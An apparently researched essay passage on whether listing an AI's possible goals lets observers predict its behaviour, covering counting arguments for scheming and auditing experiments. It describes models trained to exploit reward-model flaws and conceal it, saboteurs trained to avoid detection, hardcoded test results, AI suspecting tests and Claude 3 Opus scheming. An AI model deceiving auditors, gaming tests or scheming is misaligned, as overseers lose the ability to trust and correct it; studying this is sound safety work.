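Another view is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from the text it reads, and that later training mostly selects one of them. The model's goals would then be those of a recognisable persona, so a list of personas might cover the possible goals. Picking one of the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o takes only 21 bits.

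Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. Nadaf's experiments traced one model's broad misbehaviour to directions in its internal activity that already distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a new character by training it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI called PRISM-4, which had a peculiar habit. The documents included no conversations in which the model practised the habit, but it showed the habit when told that it was PRISM-4.

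These experiments show that text can give a model a character, but identifying the character may not reveal its motives. *From personas to intentions* argues that most research on personas describes behaviour in familiar situations and doesn't look for evidence that would distinguish between the motives that could explain it. It adds that some motives may be impossible to describe in ordinary language. If so, a list of every goal that can be described in 50 words would leave them out.

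### Does the number of goals show which are likely?

Observers must also decide how much prior weight to give each goal, and some writers do this by counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* compares the three kinds of model by how many of each there could be. There can be only a few Luthers, because pointing reliably to the Bible is difficult, but anyone who shared Pascal's beliefs about God could become another Pascal. Similarly, almost any long-term goal could give an AI that understands its situation a reason to behave well until training is over. Carlsmith separates a strict version of the argument, which gives equal weight to every goal that does well in training, from a hazier one, which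 concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be so many ways to end up with it.

Hubinger's case also depends on the order in which a model learns things. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?*, training soon finds simple goals that are highly correlated with the intended one, and refining them further brings little benefit. Learning more about the world keeps improving performance for longer. The model may therefore understand its own training before it has the intended goal, and it can then score well by pretending to have that goal.

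*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that counting assumes a poor prior. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data, since most functions that fit the training examples are wrong elsewhere. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits contradict that prediction. Of the roughly 10^30 ways to label 100 test images, only about 170,000 contain three errors or fewer. If all labellings were equally likely, nearly every network would get about half the images wrong, but networks trained on correct labels had an average error below 3%.

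Defenders of counting reply that networks do well on new data because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent this kind of failure. Nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for goals. The comparison with test images is also weak because developers notice when a network misreads digits, since it does badly on new images from the same source, but a schemer would pass that kind of test.

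The objection succeeds against the strict version, because nothing justifies giving all goals equal weight. Simplicity, speed and the starting text all affect which goals training produces, and Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations for and against scheming. Training might favour scheming because one general motive can produce good performance everywhere. But working out how good behaviour serves a distant goal takes extra computation, which training may discourage. A schemer that spends long enough doing nothing but earning reward might also lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

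Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, doubts that the long-term goals needed for deception would form early. A model that understood its situation in the first stage of training would expect much more training and supervision. It would have a reason to pretend only if it cared more about what it could achieve afterward than about everything before then.

If scheming goals outnumber the others by a million to one, the mistake bound rises by only about 20. But if every goal has equal weight, the chance of a goal without scheming is about one in a million. If schemers behave just as well in training, good behaviour can't improve those odds, so the dispute over the prior matters most in the case where the mistake bound is least informative.

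### Searching for a planted goal

To find out how well observers can identify a goal, researchers plant one in a model and let auditors look for it. The best-known example is a model that secretly exploits the flaws of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. Its training text includes documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training teaches the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The auditors succeed if they discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

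According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective when Marks and colleagues ran the original game in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the objective only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

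Access to the training data made a large difference, so a later experiment removed it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the data won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model. With a new tool that translates the model's internal activity into English, they won 12% to 15% of the time.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented study, beat agents that could search everything. The agents with full access had given too little prior weight to the true explanation. They expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

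*AuditBench* turns the game into a standard test. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, hidden loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and growing peppier as a conversation continues. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four models by different methods and trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and won if any of its ten guesses was right.

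The agent won 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. It did not have the list of 14 behaviours. With the list, it could have won 71% of the time by naming ten of them at random, without questioning the model.

Telling 14 known candidates apart takes less than four bits of information. The agents struggled to think of the right candidate, and Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than generating one. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that inspected the model's activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. With another model, the agents had summaries describing its growing enthusiasm but mistook this for a tendency to agree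 with users.

Models can supply some of the missing hypotheses themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a model describe habits it has learned. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models, but an agent using it succeeded only 59% of the time. The agent still had to pick out the true description from the false ones. When the researchers applied the adapter to a model that exploits reward models, it revealed 16 of that model's 52 biases but never the goal behind them.

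### Would a list have helped?

None of these studies compares the same search with and without a list. The closest evidence comes from another of Anthropic's agents, which writes tests for a behaviour that researchers have named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. That is far better than the 13% or 42% for an open search, but the tasks differ in more than the presence of a list, because a test for one named behaviour doesn't have to uncover the motive behind dozens of others.

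The evidence can be hard to interpret even when there are only two possible labels. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models to classify as saboteurs or harmless. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with them. Within two hours, the human found all three saboteurs, none of which had learned to hide, and cleared the other two models. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two saboteurs, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations.

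A very long list creates a different problem, because many of its entries are nearly the same. In the list of 10^20 goals, each goal has up to 40 others that differ from it by a single step in one concern. Denamganaï (2026) tested how well the English translations of a model's activity separate similar descriptions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The true description beat descriptions of unrelated activity in all 320 comparisons, but it beat descriptions with a single wrong claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These claims were about the text given to the model, and they should be easier to settle than claims about its goals.

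Testing the goals one at a time isn't practical either, because it would take about three million years at a million goals a second. The halving algorithm avoids this only if the observers have a quicker way to find the majority prediction among the surviving goals.

### From a goal to a prediction

A goal predicts what an AI will do only if we also know what the AI believes. Someone who knew that a model wanted to exploit reward models wouldn't expect chocolate in every recipe unless they also knew about the invented study. If the goal takes 50 words to state and each of the 52 biases takes another 50, the goal accounts for 500 bits and the beliefs for 26,000. Observers who don't know the beliefs must include them in the hypotheses, so the bound rises from 500 to 26,500 mistakes.

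An AI's beliefs about whether it is being tested are especially important. If it pursues its goal openly only when it thinks nobody is watching, observers can't predict what it will do without knowing what it thinks. Anthropic's translation tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems on a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations examined.

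The AI's abilities matter too. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that wants a high reward figure in the log files. If its best option is to pass the tests, it passes them and looks just like an AI that wants to do the job. If it can edit the files, it may do that instead. The same goal leads to the conduct that training rewards only in the first case.

The same goal can also lead to different strategies. Treutlein and colleagues created training examples by telling a model to sabotage its developer's work. They told it to do as much damage as possible in one set of instructions and to avoid detection in another. The automated agent caught the saboteur trained on examples from the first set but missed the two trained on examples from the second.

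An AI can also fail at what it is trying to do, so predictions based on the right goal are sometimes wrong. Suppose this happens once in a hundred decisions. Over a million decisions, predictions based on the true goal are wrong 10,000 times, and the earlier bound of about 2.4 × (L + m) mistakes comes to roughly 24,000. The 66 bits for the goal contribute only about 160 of these.

### Goals that agree, mix or change

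Several goals can fit everything an AI has done. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, points out that the best fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave identically in training. Having several goals that fit equally well doesn't raise the mistake bound, but their predictions may first differ when a schemer has a real chance to seize power.

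The true goal may also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that exploits flaws in its tests when it writes code but behaves as intended in conversation. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, occasionally schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others. If an AI could have any of the 10^20 goals in each of 100 known contexts, the bound would be 100 × 66.4, or about 6,640 mistakes. If the boundaries between contexts are unknown, describing them takes more bits.

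Goals might also change after release. According to the follow-up essay, this will probably become more likely as AIs gain memory, learn continuously and communicate with each other. The essay compares this change to cultural change among people, and suggests that an AI's own reflection may be the main source of its motives. A list based only on what training rewards would miss goals that arise this way.

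Observers can allow for a change of goal by treating a schedule, such as "goal A until decision t, then goal B", as one hypothesis. With 10^20 choices for each goal and a million possible times for the change, there are 10^46 schedules, so the bound is 152 mistakes. Each further change adds at most about 86. The bound therefore stays manageable if the goal changes occasionally, but it grows without limit if the goal keeps changing.

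### Leaving room for "none of these"

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists goals that a fictional AI called Agent-3 might have, including reward, distorted versions of the intended goals, and proxies that merely correlated with reward in training. It also has a category for "Other goals". Giving some weight to such a category seems prudent, but its effect on the mistake bound depends on whether it yields predictions.

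If the "none of these" option makes no predictions, it can't affect the vote. The listed goals keep the same weights relative to one another, so the bound is still 66 mistakes if the true goal is on the list, but there is no bound if it isn't.

If the observers ever make a 67th mistake, none of the 10^20 goals is left, so they know that the list is incomplete or that one of their other assumptions is wrong. But an AI whose real goal is missing from the list might never cause a 67th mistake while it behaves well, because some listed goal would keep predicting its behaviour correctly.

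Observers who must never be wrong can't include "none of these" in their list of possible goals. It is compatible with anything the AI might do next, so they would have to say "I don't know" every time.

To get a bound for unlisted goals, the observers have to replace "none of these" with a larger class that does make predictions. Suppose they give half of the prior weight to the original list, a quarter to all goals of 50 words, and the last quarter to all weight settings of a network with 7 billion weights. Within each class, every hypothesis has an equal share:

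| Smallest class that contains the target | Share of prior weight | Mistake bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 concerns at ten strengths | 1/2 | 67 |
| Any goal in 50 words | 1/4 | 502 |
| Any setting of the weights | 1/4 | 112 billion |

The first two rows assume that the observers know enough about the AI's beliefs and abilities to predict what it would do given each goal. The last row doesn't need this assumption, because the AI's own weights are one of the settings and determine what it does. It also covers an AI with no recognisable goal, but the bound is again the number of bits in its weights file.
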